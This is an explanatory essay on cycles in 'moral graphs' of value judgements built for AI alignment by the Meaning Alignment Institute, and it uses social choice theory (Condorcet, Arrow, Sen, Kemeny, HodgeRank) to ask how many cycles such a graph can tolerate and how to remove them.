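# Cycles in moral graphs: what they mean and how many an aggregated graph of value judgements can tolerate

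## What a moral graph is and what counts as a cycle in it

A moral graph records which values a group of people judge wiser than others. Each value is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one value to another when the group judges the second wiser in some kind of situation, such as advising a person in distress. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that had won a grant from OpenAI for the project, published the design in August 2023 in a post titled *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*. A company that trains a chatbot needs some statement of how the chatbot should behave, and the institute wanted that statement to come from the public. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the first trial, in which 500 Americans supplied the values and judged them against one another.

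The arrows sometimes form a cycle. For example, people may judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. Cycles make the graph awkward to use, because following the arrows towards greater wisdom leads back to the starting point.

Klingefjord and colleagues ask people about pairs of values, though letting them vote for the values they like best would be simpler. They reject voting for two reasons. Values depend on circumstances, and a national tally doesn't record which value suits which situation. People also learn, and in a vote, what most of them believe now outweighs what some have come to understand. Asking about pairs is meant to capture that learning.

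*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains the choice of values over opinions with the case of a Christian girl who asks ChatGPT whether to have an abortion. People asked for their preferences about the reply disagree over whether it should recommend keeping the baby, and if asked for principles, they may offer "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The hope is that people who disagree on both questions can still agree about what a good adviser would pay attention to.

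### From an interview to an arrow

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey panel, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three scenarios: the abortion question, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, or a request to describe the weapons the January 6th rioters used. The median participant finished in 15 minutes.

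The process began with an interview in which a chatbot running on GPT-4 asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, then asked follow-up questions. If a participant replied with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asked for a personal story, or for someone the participant admired and what that person would look out for. The aim was to identify a value in a narrow sense that the study takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, meaning a criterion people use in choosing that is not merely a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects what the person cares about.

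The chatbot wrote the result up as a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. The list matters most because it distinguishes values that share a name. Klingefjord (2024), in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk on the study, gives the example of honesty. One person being honest notices how the words feel in the body, another watches for words that a listener might take too strongly, and a third wants rigorous methods behind every claim. All three would say they value honesty, but they would get different cards.

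Nearly all participants (97%) arrived at a card, though not always one they were comfortable with. One participant opened by calling abortion murder and ended with a card titled "Religious Adherence", about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people to follow a false religion, and accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The card in the transcript has no such limit. This is only one transcript, but it shows that a card in the graph can be somewhat broader than the view of the person who supplied it.

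Many people care about the same things, so the next step was to merge duplicate cards. For each new card, the software looked up existing cards with similar lists, and a language model judged whether any of them described the same value. The main test was whether someone following one list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other. If the model found a match, the participant saw the older card and said how well it fitted. Klingefjord and colleagues checked the merged cards with participants afterwards, and 95% of them felt that their card represented them well.

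A language model then sorted the cards into groups that might be more and less wise versions of each other, picked a pair, and wrote a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other. Each story had a context, a short phrase naming the kind of situation in which the move takes place. In one story, with the context "When motivation is an issue", the narrator starts out believing in discipline, ends up exhausted, and then spends hours happily reading about astronomy after a chat with a friend. The narrator concludes that curiosity does what discipline was supposed to do, and does it better. To build the story, the model first named what the two values had in common, then what the move had clarified, then how each item on the old value's list would change.

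Each participant saw three such stories, chosen because they were close to the participant's own value, and answered yes, no or not sure to whether the person in the story had become wiser. If everyone answered all three, there were 1,500 answers for the whole graph.

An edge is an arrow that survives this process. The study formally defines an edge as one participant's judgement, but its account of the procedure requires a majority to agree, and it describes the published graph as showing broad agreement. Each edge in that graph is therefore a collective judgement, and a cycle is a circle of these judgements. The final graph had 85 values and 100 edges.

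### What participants were supposed to mean by "wiser"

The study defines one value as wiser than another, for a given person in a given context, if the person no longer needs to choose by the second value in that context once they have learned to choose by the first. The new value might clarify what mattered about the old one, as curiosity does for discipline in the astronomy story, or balance the old one against something else that matters. Edelman and colleagues give the example of honesty and tact, which conflict until a person finds a more comprehensive value, respect for the people they are talking to, and can tell from it when each should come first.

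"Wiser" is narrower than "better" or "preferred". A parent might stop worrying about a child's curiosity and start worrying about the health of the whole family. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a shift in focus, because the parent has decided that a different good matters and has not found a better way to serve the old one. Such a shift should not produce an edge in the graph.

It is less clear whether participants kept to this meaning. They judged a story written by a model whose task was to make the move look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the format does not guarantee that people used the word as intended, and that a convincing story might sway them. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the same 500 people, describes the story question as a proxy for whether one value is more comprehensive than the other.

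### Four values at the corners of a square

The vocabulary for the shape of a graph is easiest to learn from a small one. Put four values, A, B, C and D, at the corners of a square, and let every arrow concern the same context. Suppose participants judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and D wiser than C. Three edges now run along three sides of the square:

A → B → C → D

Each points from the less wise value to the wiser. The side between D and A is empty, and so are the two diagonals.

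This graph is acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads from a value back to itself. It is also incomplete, because three of the six possible pairs have no edge. Incompleteness is separate from having cycles, since a graph with many missing edges can be acyclic and one with no missing edges can contain many cycles.

Once participants also compare A with C, the values A, B and C form a closed triad, meaning that every pair has an edge. If participants judge C wiser than A, the values can be ranked from least to most wise as A, B, C. If they judge A wiser than C, the arrows run A → B → C → A, a cycle of length three (the length is the number of edges). This cycle could not have appeared before anyone compared A with C, whatever participants thought. A cycle of length three can appear only in a closed triad, so a graph with few closed triads offers few opportunities to find one.

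Longer cycles don't need closed triads. If both diagonals are empty and participants judge A wiser than D, the arrows run all the way round the square and form a cycle of length four. If participants then compare A and C, the new edge creates a cycle of three whichever way it points. A → C gives A → C → D → A, and C → A gives A → B → C → A. Any longer cycle can be shortened in the same way, so if every pair has an edge, a graph with any cycle also has a cycle of three.

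### Silence and contradiction

A reader can infer very little from a missing edge. The model may never have written a story about that pair, or participants may have been unsure, disagreed too much for an edge to form, or decided that neither value replaces the other. The last of these happened in the published study's parenting scenario. Participants saw no better option between igniting a child's curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, because they had no third value for deciding when each should apply. Both values stay in the graph with no edge between them, so a chatbot that consults it gets no guidance on that pair, conflicting or otherwise.

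Whether a cycle is worse than a gap depends on transitivity. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "is a friend of" is not, because a friend of your friend may not be your friend.

Suppose "wiser than" is transitive, and take the cycle A → B → C → A. The first two arrows imply that C is wiser than A, but the third means that A is wiser than C. A would then be wiser than itself, which is absurd, so at least one of the three judgements must be dropped. The values in an acyclic graph can always be listed so that every arrow points forwards, which is impossible if the graph has a cycle. However many edges are missing from the acyclic graph, they can be added pointing forwards too, without contradicting the existing ones.

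If "wiser than" is not transitive, the same three arrows may all be correct, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons must be transitive. The arrows also contradict one another only if they apply to the same context. If people judge curiosity wiser than discipline when motivation is the issue, and the reverse when safety is the issue, their judgements are compatible. Ignoring the contexts and combining the arrows would create a cycle that is not in anyone's judgements. And since each arrow is a majority view, the three arrows can contradict one another even if no participant's own judgements do.

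The shortest possible cycle has two edges, one from A to B and one from B to A, since a one-edge cycle would need a story about someone moving from a value to itself. The first edge means that B is wiser than A and the second that A is wiser than B, so they contradict each other directly. A vote between two candidates could hardly produce this conflict, because a majority for one is a majority against the other. But the edges in a moral graph rest on separate stories. A model can write one about discipline giving way to curiosity and another about curiosity maturing into discipline, and the same people might find both persuasive.

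Under the study's definition, two cards that express the same value in different words could each satisfy the "no longer needs" clause with respect to the other, because each makes the other unnecessary. Yet nobody would call either card wiser. The merging step should catch such pairs before anyone compares them, but it can also wrongly merge cards that express different values. Suppose the graph contains A → B → C and a separate card A′ that participants judged wiser than C. This graph has no cycle, but merging A and A′ would create one without any participant changing their mind.

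### Why the votes have to chain

Klingefjord and colleagues want to find the wisest values for a context, but most values have no direct comparison with most others, so their method has to pass support along the arrows. This makes it important whether the moral graph's relation is transitive. Transitivity wouldn't matter to a reader who only looked up individual pairs.

In the design post's example, Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. The Meaning Alignment Institute proposes to count Alice as backing Carla's value too, because Alice has already recognised Betty's judgement in this area. Both votes then count towards Carla's value, although Alice never compared it with her own and may never have read Carla's card. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to refer you to the best person they know,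 then following the referrals. They implemented it with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages.

The design post notes that a more cautious option would be to count only direct votes, which would be easier to defend as democratic. It also proposes an adjustable setting for how far along the chain to go, and says that chaining seems especially fair when the graph is acyclic, because people then roughly agree about which values are wiser. If an arrow from Carla's value back to Alice's created a cycle, Alice's support would pass to Betty's value, then to Carla's, and then back to her original value, so her vote would partly count against her own judgement that Betty's value was wiser.

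Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume some transitivity, which they say seems to hold for at least one step and needs more research. Their evidence is a follow-up survey that showed participants their own value beside one neighbour that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. Asked whether their value had ended up in a fair position, 89% said yes. This gives some support to the two arrows on either side of the participant's value. It is weaker evidence for transitivity, because accepting a place between two neighbours doesn't require comparing them with each other.

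The number of cycles matters a good deal to the case for this method, and the reported number is small. Klingefjord and colleagues write that their participants built a "coherent graph with only one small cycle". The Meaning Alignment Institute had earlier explained that a coherent result does not point in conflicting directions that cancel each other out. The low number of cycles may be evidence that Americans largely agree on what is wise, but the graph compares few of its values directly. Its 85 values make 3,570 pairs, and 100 edges can cover fewer than 3% of them. Many of those pairs would make no sense to compare, and filtering the edges before publication also affected which cycles could be found. The significance of "only one small cycle" therefore depends on how many cycles such a graph could have shown and what a cycle would have meant.

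## How consistent people produce a collective cycle

Majority judgements can form a cycle even when every member of the group has a consistent ranking, answers honestly and judges every pair in the same context. A cycle therefore doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves by holding every opinion in it.

### A hundred people and four values

Imagine 100 people who judge four values, A, B, C and D, for a single context. Each has a complete ranking in mind. With the wisest value first, the rankings are:

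- 40 people: A, B, C, D
- 35 people: B, C, A, D
- 25 people: C, A, B, D

When they vote on each pair, 65 people put A above B (the groups of 40 and 25), 75 put B above C (the 40 and the 35), and 60 put C above A (the 35 and the 25). Everyone puts D last.

| Judgement | Support | Margin | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wiser than B | 65 | 30 | the 35 |
| B wiser than C | 75 | 50 | the 25 |
| C wiser than A | 60 | 20 | the 40 |
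| A, B and C each wiser than D | 100 | 100 | nobody |

An edge's support is the share of voters who back it, and its margin is that share minus the share who back the opposite edge. Arrows in a moral graph point to the wiser value, so these votes produce the cycle A → C → B → A and three arrows leading out of D.

Nobody in the group holds the circular view. Each person agrees with two edges of the cycle and rejects the third, so the three edges' support counts add up to 200, two for each of the 100 people. If they all saw the finished graph, everyone would say that exactly one edge in the cycle is wrong, but 40 people would reject C over A, 35 would reject A over B and 25 would reject B over C.

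The cycle arises because the two majorities overlap too little. Of the 100 people, 65 put A above B and 75 put B above C, but only 40 do both, and the other 60 put C above A. In general, if shares p and q of a group back two consecutive steps, the share that backs both is at least p + q − 1. In this example, the share is exactly that minimum, 0.65 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.40.

The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this problem in 1785, and it is now called Condorcet's paradox. The usual example needs only three voters, who rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) treats the paradox as a problem of merging graphs. Each voter submits a graph without cycles that has an edge between every pair of options, and majority rule combines these into a graph that also has an edge for every pair but contains a cycle. A moral graph also combines individual graphs,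 but each participant submits only a few edges.

### Majorities can form any pattern

In 1953 David McGarvey proved that any pattern of majorities can come from voters with consistent rankings. So for any graph with one arrow between every two values, there is a group of consistent people whose majority votes would produce it.

The proof builds the group two people at a time. To make X beat Y, it adds one person who ranks X first, Y second and the remaining values in some order, and another who ranks those remaining values in the reverse order, then X, then Y. Both rank X above Y, but they disagree on every other pair, so their rankings of those pairs cancel out. Repeating this for each pair produces the whole pattern.

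The method uses n(n − 1) people for n values, which would be 7,140 people for the 85 values of the published moral graph. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) credits Stearns (1959) with cutting the number to n + 2, or 87 people. In a sequel, *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) checked that five people can produce every possible pattern on up to 12 values, and found patterns on 22 values that five people can't produce.

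So a cycle in a majority graph is no evidence that any participant was inconsistent. Participants can also be inconsistent without producing a cycle. If 60 people rank A, B, C and the other 40 hold the circular view, the majorities still give the order A, B, C, and the graph doesn't show that the 40 were inconsistent.

McGarvey's theorem covers only the direction of the arrows, but a theorem by Debord, cited in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020), covers the margins. If the margins are counted in votes and are all odd or all even, some group of consistent voters will produce them. The theorem lets the group be as large as necessary. If the margins are instead specified as shares of the group, some combinations are impossible, which is why a higher threshold can exclude cycles.

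### Which opinions rule a cycle out

McGarvey's voters can hold any mixture of rankings. Some mixtures can't produce a cycle.

In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, somebody must hold both A over B and B over C, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. That person ranks the three values A, B, C. By the same reasoning, somebody else ranks them B, C, A, and a third person ranks them C, A, B. Between them, these rankings put every value in first, middle and last place, so the three values can't form a cycle if the whole group agrees that a particular one of them is not the wisest, not the least wise, or not in the middle.

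The economist Amartya Sen published this condition in 1966 and called it value restriction. If it holds for every three options and the number of voters is odd, so that no pair ties, the majorities form a complete ranking.

The 100 people violate the condition because each of A, B and C is ranked first by some of them, second by others and last by the rest. If the smallest group, the 25 people who rank C, A, B, ranked C, B, A instead, nobody would rank B last and the condition would hold. The majorities would then be 60 for B over A, 75 for B over C and 60 for C over A, which gives the order B, C, A with no cycle.

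The best-known case of value restriction predates Sen's paper. Suppose a set of values differ only in how far an adviser should steer a person in distress, from leaving them entirely free to telling them what to do. Each participant has a favourite point on this scale and thinks less of a value the further it lies from that point in either direction. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, called such preferences single-peaked and showed in 1948 that majorities among people who have them do not cycle. If the participants are lined up by their favourites, the middle person's favourite beats any value to its left, because that person and everyone to their right prefer it. It beats any value to its right in the same way. Removing this favourite and repeating the process with the remaining values produces a complete ranking.

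No arrangement of A, B and C on a line makes all 100 people's preferences single-peaked. Whichever option is in the middle, some people rank it last, which nobody with single-peaked preferences would do.

People often disagree along more than one dimension, for example over how directive an adviser should be and how much weight to give the family's wishes. With two dimensions, the protection against cycles disappears. Suppose three people are at the corners of a triangle whose sides are all 4 units long, and each judges nearer values wiser. One value lies on each side, 1 unit from the corner where that side begins as one goes round the triangle. Each person is then 1 unit from one value, 3 units from another and about 3.6 from the third. Each person's ranking is consistent, but together they form the three rankings of Condorcet's paradox.

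Richard McKelvey (1976) and Norman Schofield (1978) showed that when options vary along several dimensions, there is usually no point that beats every other by majority vote. A chain of majority votes can then lead from any point to any other, so whoever sets the order of the votes can steer the group to any outcome. McKelvey assumed that people prefer points closer to their favourite, while Schofield needed only that their preferences vary smoothly. These results apply when people can choose any point in the space, so they don't predict a cycle among 85 particular cards. But Black's result doesn't rule out cycles when people disagree along several dimensions at once, as they surely do about abortion.

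### Deciding one pair at a time

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority rule, so a better voting rule would not cure it. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and he set two conditions. If everyone ranks X above Y, the collective ranking should too. The collective order of X and Y should also depend only on how people order those two options. He proved that only a dictatorship, where the collective ranking always copies one particular person's, meets both conditions.

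The second demand, independence, causes the problem. Suppose a second group of 100 people in which 60 hold the circular view (A over B, B over C and C over A), 20 hold the opposite circular view, 15 rank the values B, A, C and 5 rank them A, C, B. The votes are the same as in the first group, with 65 for A over B, 75 for B over C and 60 for C over A. But everyone in the first group is consistent, while 80 people in the second contradict themselves. A rule that counts each pair separately gets the same numbers from both groups, so it makes no use of the first group's consistency. This helps explain why the outcome is sometimes inconsistent.

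Rules that break independence can always produce an order. The Borda count, for example, gives each value one point every time a person ranks it above another value. In the example, A gets 65 + 40 + 100 = 205 points, B gets 35 + 75 + 100 = 210, C gets 185 and D gets none, so B comes first. Without C on the list, however, A beats B by 165 points to 135. The order of A and B depends on whether C is on the list, even when nobody changes their mind about A and B, which is strange for a record of which of two values is wiser.

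A moral graph satisfies independence because only the votes on a pair of values determine the edge between them. Endriss and Grandi prove that if a rule decides each edge separately, treats everybody alike, and never drops an edge because it gained support, it must be a quota rule. Under a quota rule, an edge enters the graph when enough people accept it, so the designer can choose only the quota.

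But Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that always return a full ranking, and a moral graph can leave pairs undecided. A quota well above half often leaves pairs undecided and can exclude cycles.

### How high a threshold excludes cycles

A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most k − 1 edges of a k-edge cycle, because agreeing with all k would place a value above itself. A group of h people therefore supplies at most h(k − 1) agreements across the k edges. The average support for an edge is then at most (k − 1)/k of the group, and at least one edge has no more than that. If an edge enters the graph only when more than (k − 1)/k of the group agrees with it, that edge is left out and the cycle cannot form.

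Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence*, state that a cycle of k values can occur if the share of votes required for each edge is at most (k − 1)/k, and not otherwise. That limit is two thirds for a cycle of three, 75% for a cycle of four and 90% for a cycle of ten. For example, suppose k people rank the k values by following the same circular list, each starting at a different place. Every edge of the cycle then gets k − 1 votes out of k. Since a cycle can't contain more values than the graph does, a threshold above (n − 1)/n excludes every cycle among n values.

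The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura extended the result to other voting rules. A set of people is "winning" if their agreement is enough to create an edge. The Nakamura number of a rule is the smallest number of winning sets that have no member in common, and cycles are impossible if there are fewer options than this number. For majority rule among 100 people the number is three, because any two majorities share a member, but the 65, the 75 and the 60 in the example have no member common to all three. If an edge needs 67 votes out of 100, each winning set leaves out at most 33 people, so three of them leave out at most 99 and must share at least one person. Four winning sets can have no member in common, so the number is four, and three options can't form a cycle.

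For the 100 people, a two-thirds threshold removes two edges: A over B, which has 65%, and C over A, which has 60%. B over C stays, as do the three edges over D. The remaining graph is consistent, but it has no judgement between A and B or between A and C. A threshold of 61% would also have broken this cycle while keeping A over B, but you could only know that after seeing the votes, and another group might produce a cycle with 65% on every edge.

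A two-thirds threshold can also leave longer cycles. For example, four people might rank four values ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. A then beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with 75% support, while A ties with C and B ties with D. With a threshold of 70%, the graph has a cycle of four and no cycle of three. Raising the threshold removes edges, which may eliminate the short cycles but leave the long one.

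To exclude every cycle among 85 values, the threshold must be above 84/85, or about 98.8%. In a group of 100, each edge then needs 99 votes (98 would still allow a cycle of 50 values). If 85 or fewer people judge a pair, a single dissenter removes the edge. In the example, only the edges over D would remain, so an adviser who consulted the graph would learn only to avoid D. The threshold is this high because it covers the worst case, a cycle through all 85 values with the dissenters spread evenly round it. Most groups would have no cycle at a much lower threshold, but a designer who relies on that is guessing about people's opinions.

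A less demanding threshold still helps a method that passes support along chains of arrows, as the moral graph's does. If A over B and B over C each have more than 75% support, the formula p + q − 1 shows that more than half the group puts A above C, even if nobody was asked to compare the two. Bare majorities don't guarantee this, and in the example only 40% agree with the chain's conclusion.

All of this assumes that the same people judge every pair, because the proof counts how many edges of the cycle each person accepts. Suppose instead that the 40 people who rank A, B, C, D judge only A against B, the 35 judge only B against C, and the 25 judge only C against A. Each vote is unanimous, so the result is a cycle with 100% support on every edge, which no threshold could remove.

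The published moral graph is closer to this case than to the one in the proof. A participant's three answers were just enough to cover the three sides of a triangle, but Klingefjord and colleagues did not design the study to ensure that they would, so different edges of a cycle probably come from mostly different people. If random samples of the same population had judged each pair, their votes would estimate what the whole population thinks, apart from sampling error. But the samples were not random, since participants saw stories close to their own values. People who started from different values may have judged different parts of the graph, and high support on each edge does not rule out a cycle.

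### The chance of a cycle among random rankings

Researchers traditionally estimate the probability of a cycle by assuming that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally probable. They call this assumption impartial culture.

Three voters can each rank three options in six ways, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle in one direction needs one voter for each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and these can be assigned to the voters in six ways. A cycle in the other direction can arise in six more ways, so if all combinations are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6%.

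The chance of a cycle grows somewhat with more voters. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud worked out the limit in 1952, and *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives a short derivation. It treats a ranking as answers to three questions: is A above B, is B above C, and is C above A? The three majorities can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so if they were independent there would be a cycle 25% of the time. But a consistent voter never answers yes to all three questions or no to all three. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, any two of a voter's answers therefore have a correlation of −1/3, and so do a large group's vote totals on any two questions. Individual consistency thus partly carries over to the group, making three matching majorities less likely and lowering the chance of a cycle to 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or about 8.8%.

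The chance rises with the number of options. Harrison-Trainor collects the probabilities that some option beats all the others, from which the chance that none does follows:

| Options | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overall winner, three voters | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 27.1% |
| No overall winner, very many voters | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% | 41.5% |

With ten options and very many voters, the chance that no option beats all the others is almost 49%. With four or more options, these figures understate the chance of a cycle, because a cycle can exist below a winner. If all 100 people moved D from last place to first, D would win every vote, but A, B and C would still form a cycle. In a graph as large as the published one, some cycle would be almost certain if participants had random rankings and compared every pair. The 85 values contain 98,770 sets of three,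 and on average 8.8% of those, or nearly 8,700, would form cycles.

Hardly anybody thinks real opinions follow impartial culture. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) adopts it as a starting point but calls it strong and possibly unrealistic. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, illustrates the problem with friends choosing a holiday rental. Someone who likes the beach will rank most of the beach houses high, so similar options end up close together. Some houses are also better than others, and most of the friends will tend to rank those higher.

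In a large group, even a slight shared leaning changes the result completely. Colin Mallows proposed a model in 1957 with one reference ranking, in which other rankings become less probable the more swaps of neighbouring options it takes to reach them. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) points out that, as the number of voters grows, the option at the top of the reference ranking becomes almost certain to beat all the others. Researchers use the model for voters who are trying to discover a hidden truth and sometimes get it wrong. Judgements of wisdom would fit it if there were a fact about which value is wiser and participants perceived it imperfectly. The 8.8% therefore depends on a perfect balance between the options. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that, with random rankings,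 cycles become even more likely when every pairwise vote is nearly a tie.

A cycle is most likely in a population that holds only the rotations of a single list, in equal numbers. With three options and three voters drawn from such a population, the chance of a cycle is 2/9, or about 22%, four times the figure for random rankings. William Gehrlein, who wrote the standard book on the subject, argued that random rankings are the worst case and that cycles must be less likely in real groups, but Sauermann disproves this. Sauermann also cites a proof by Tsetlin and colleagues that, for three options, random rankings are the worst case as long as the majority preferences of the whole population contain no cycle.

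The 100-person example is a kind that Gehrlein overlooked. Its rankings of A, B and C are rotations of one list, in unequal numbers. If you drew three people at random from a very large population with the same shares, you would get a cycle 21% of the time (6 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.25). With more people the chance would rise towards certainty, because the population itself has all three majorities that form the cycle. In Mallows's model, by contrast, a larger sample makes a cycle at the top disappear.

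## The view that cycles are errors and should be removed

Mallows's model assumes that there is one correct ranking and that people's rankings are noisy versions of it. On this view, the values have a true order of wisdom, and each vote is a fallible report about one pair. A cycle is a mistake that arises when, occasionally, the reports on three pairs happen to form a circle. The sensible response is to find the order the votes best support and discard the edges that conflict with it.

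Noise can produce cycles. Suppose A is wiser than B and B is wiser than C, and each person who compares two of them is right 60% of the time. If 15 different people judge each pair, the majority on a pair is right about 79% of the time, and the three majorities form a cycle about 17% of the time. With 101 people per pair, the chance of a cycle drops to 2%. The published moral graph had 100 edges and at most 1,500 answers, so it averaged no more than 15 answers per edge.

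The view also fits the study's definition of "wiser" fairly well. Young (1994) argues in *Optimal Group Decisions* that it makes sense to look for a correct answer whenever people share an objective but disagree about the means, as when central bankers all want growth but differ over interest rates. If curiosity replaces discipline because it better achieves what discipline was meant to achieve, the two values share an aim, and there may be a fact about which one serves it better. The argument doesn't cover a parent who shifts focus from a child's curiosity to the family's health, because that shift changes the aim.

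### Condorcet's reasoning and Young's reconstruction

Condorcet thought of voting as a way to find the truth. Suppose 100 people choose between two options, one of which is objectively better, and each person independently has a 60% chance of picking it. Young calculates that a 55 to 45 vote is about 58 times as probable if the majority is right as if it is wrong. Each correct judgement is 1.5 times as probable as an incorrect one, and the majority leads by ten, so the ratio is 1.5 to the power of ten.

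In Condorcet's example, 33 of 60 voters prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c and 35 prefer c to a, so the majorities form a cycle. Young imagines that the options are ways to reduce crime (more police, longer sentences, and training for ex-convicts) and that the voters are judging which does most per dollar. For each of the six possible orders, he counts how many of the 180 pairwise votes agree with it. The order with the most agreement is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the one that makes the observed votes most probable. Here that order is b, c, a, with 104 votes, ahead of a, b, c with 100. In effect, the method removes the cycle by dropping its weakest edge, a over b.

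*Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* notes that Condorcet's way of breaking cycles gives consistent results only for three options. The economist Peyton Young worked out the general rule two centuries later. His *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988) credits Condorcet with a statistically correct method for finding the most likely ranking. This method reduces to the same count for any number of options.

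The 100 people from the earlier example all put D last, so the best order does too, and only A, B and C need sorting out. They cast 300 votes on those three pairs:

| Order, wisest first | Votes that agree | Votes that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 180 | 120 |
| B, C, A | 170 | 130 |
| C, A, B | 150 | 150 |
| B, A, C | 150 | 150 |
| A, C, B | 130 | 170 |
| C, B, A | 120 | 180 |

A, B, C comes first as long as the voters do better than chance, but their accuracy affects how much confidence the result deserves. A, B, C agrees with ten more votes than B, C, A does. If each judgement has a 60% chance of being right, the votes are therefore 58 times more probable under A, B, C than under B, C, A. If each has a 51% chance, they are only 1.5 times more probable.

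The first value in the most likely order also may not be the value most likely to be wisest. Young's 1988 article points out that Borda's count sometimes gives a better estimate of the single best option. The chance that B is wisest is the sum of the chances of all the orders that begin with B. In the example, both of B's orders are fairly likely, while A has one likely order and one unlikely one. If all orders were equally probable beforehand, B is most likely to be wisest when judgements are right less than about 50.5% of the time, and A is above that. The range that favours B is tiny here, but even someone who accepts the whole error view has to decide whether they want the most likely order or the value most likely to be wisest.

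### Which edge to cut

The simplest repair is to delete the smallest feedback arc set, which is the smallest set of edges whose removal leaves the graph acyclic. In the example, deleting any one of the three edges is enough. Deleting C over A leaves the order A, B, C, deleting A over B leaves B, C, A, and deleting B over C leaves C, A, B. Each value comes first in one of these orders, so minimizing deletions doesn't determine which value should rank first.

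It needs to take account of support, as Kemeny's rule does. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed measuring the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently. The rule named after him chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance to everyone's rankings. In the example, that is A, B, C, which contradicts 120 votes, compared with 130 for B, C, A and 150 for C, A, B. This is the same count as Young's, so Kemeny's rule and maximum likelihood always choose the same order.

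Kemeny's rule also solves a feedback arc set problem, with each edge weighted by its majority's margin. Any order of A, B and C must contradict at least 100 votes, because the three minorities have 35, 25 and 40 members. Contradicting a majority instead of the minority adds that majority's margin. Reversing C over A adds 20, A over B adds 30 and B over C adds 50, which gives the totals of 120, 130 and 150. The rule removes the set of edges with the smallest total margin that breaks every cycle.

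Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, works through the edges one by one:

1. List the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Take the first and lock it in.
3. Take the next and lock it in too, unless it would complete a cycle with edges already locked, in which case skip it.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

For the 100 people, the procedure first adds the edges from A, B and C over D, each with a margin of 100. It then adds B over C, with a margin of 50, and A over B, with a margin of 30. It skips C over A because that edge would complete a cycle, so A ranks first.

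Ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule both break a cycle of three at its weakest edge, so they agree when there are only three values. With four they can differ. Suppose another 100 people prefer E to F by 55 to 45, F to both G and H by 60 to 40, G to H by 51 to 49, and both G and H to E by 53 to 47. Two cycles of three run through E over F. Ranked pairs locks in F's two wins and then E over F, so it must skip G over E and H over E, and the order is E, F, G, H. Kemeny's rule minimises the total margin of the edges it removes. Removing E over F breaks both cycles and gives up a margin of 10, while removing the other two edges gives up 6 + 6 = 12, so the order is F, G, H, E. Whether E comes first or last depends on whether one strong judgement should outweigh two slightly weaker ones.

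### Giving each value a score

HodgeRank keeps every edge and gives each value a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts the margin between those values. It chooses the scores by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2011) designed the method in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* for data such as film ratings, where most comparisons are missing.

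With D left out, a value's score is the sum of its margins over the other two, counting losses as negative, divided by three. That gives A a score of (30 − 20)/3 = 3.3, B a score of (50 − 30)/3 = 6.7 and C a score of (20 − 50)/3 = −10. The margins then split like this:

| Edge | Margin | Explained by scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 30 | −3.3 | 33.3 |
| B over C | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
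| C over A | 20 | −13.3 | 33.3 |

B comes first because it beats C heavily while A loses to C, even though 65 of the 100 people think A is wiser than B. Borda's count also puts B first. Jiang and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of Borda's to data with gaps, and the two give the same order when the same number of people judge every pair.

So a designer who believes cycles are errors still doesn't know which value to recommend. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs rank A first, while HodgeRank and Borda rank B first. All four count everyone's votes equally, use the votes on every pair and return a consistent order.

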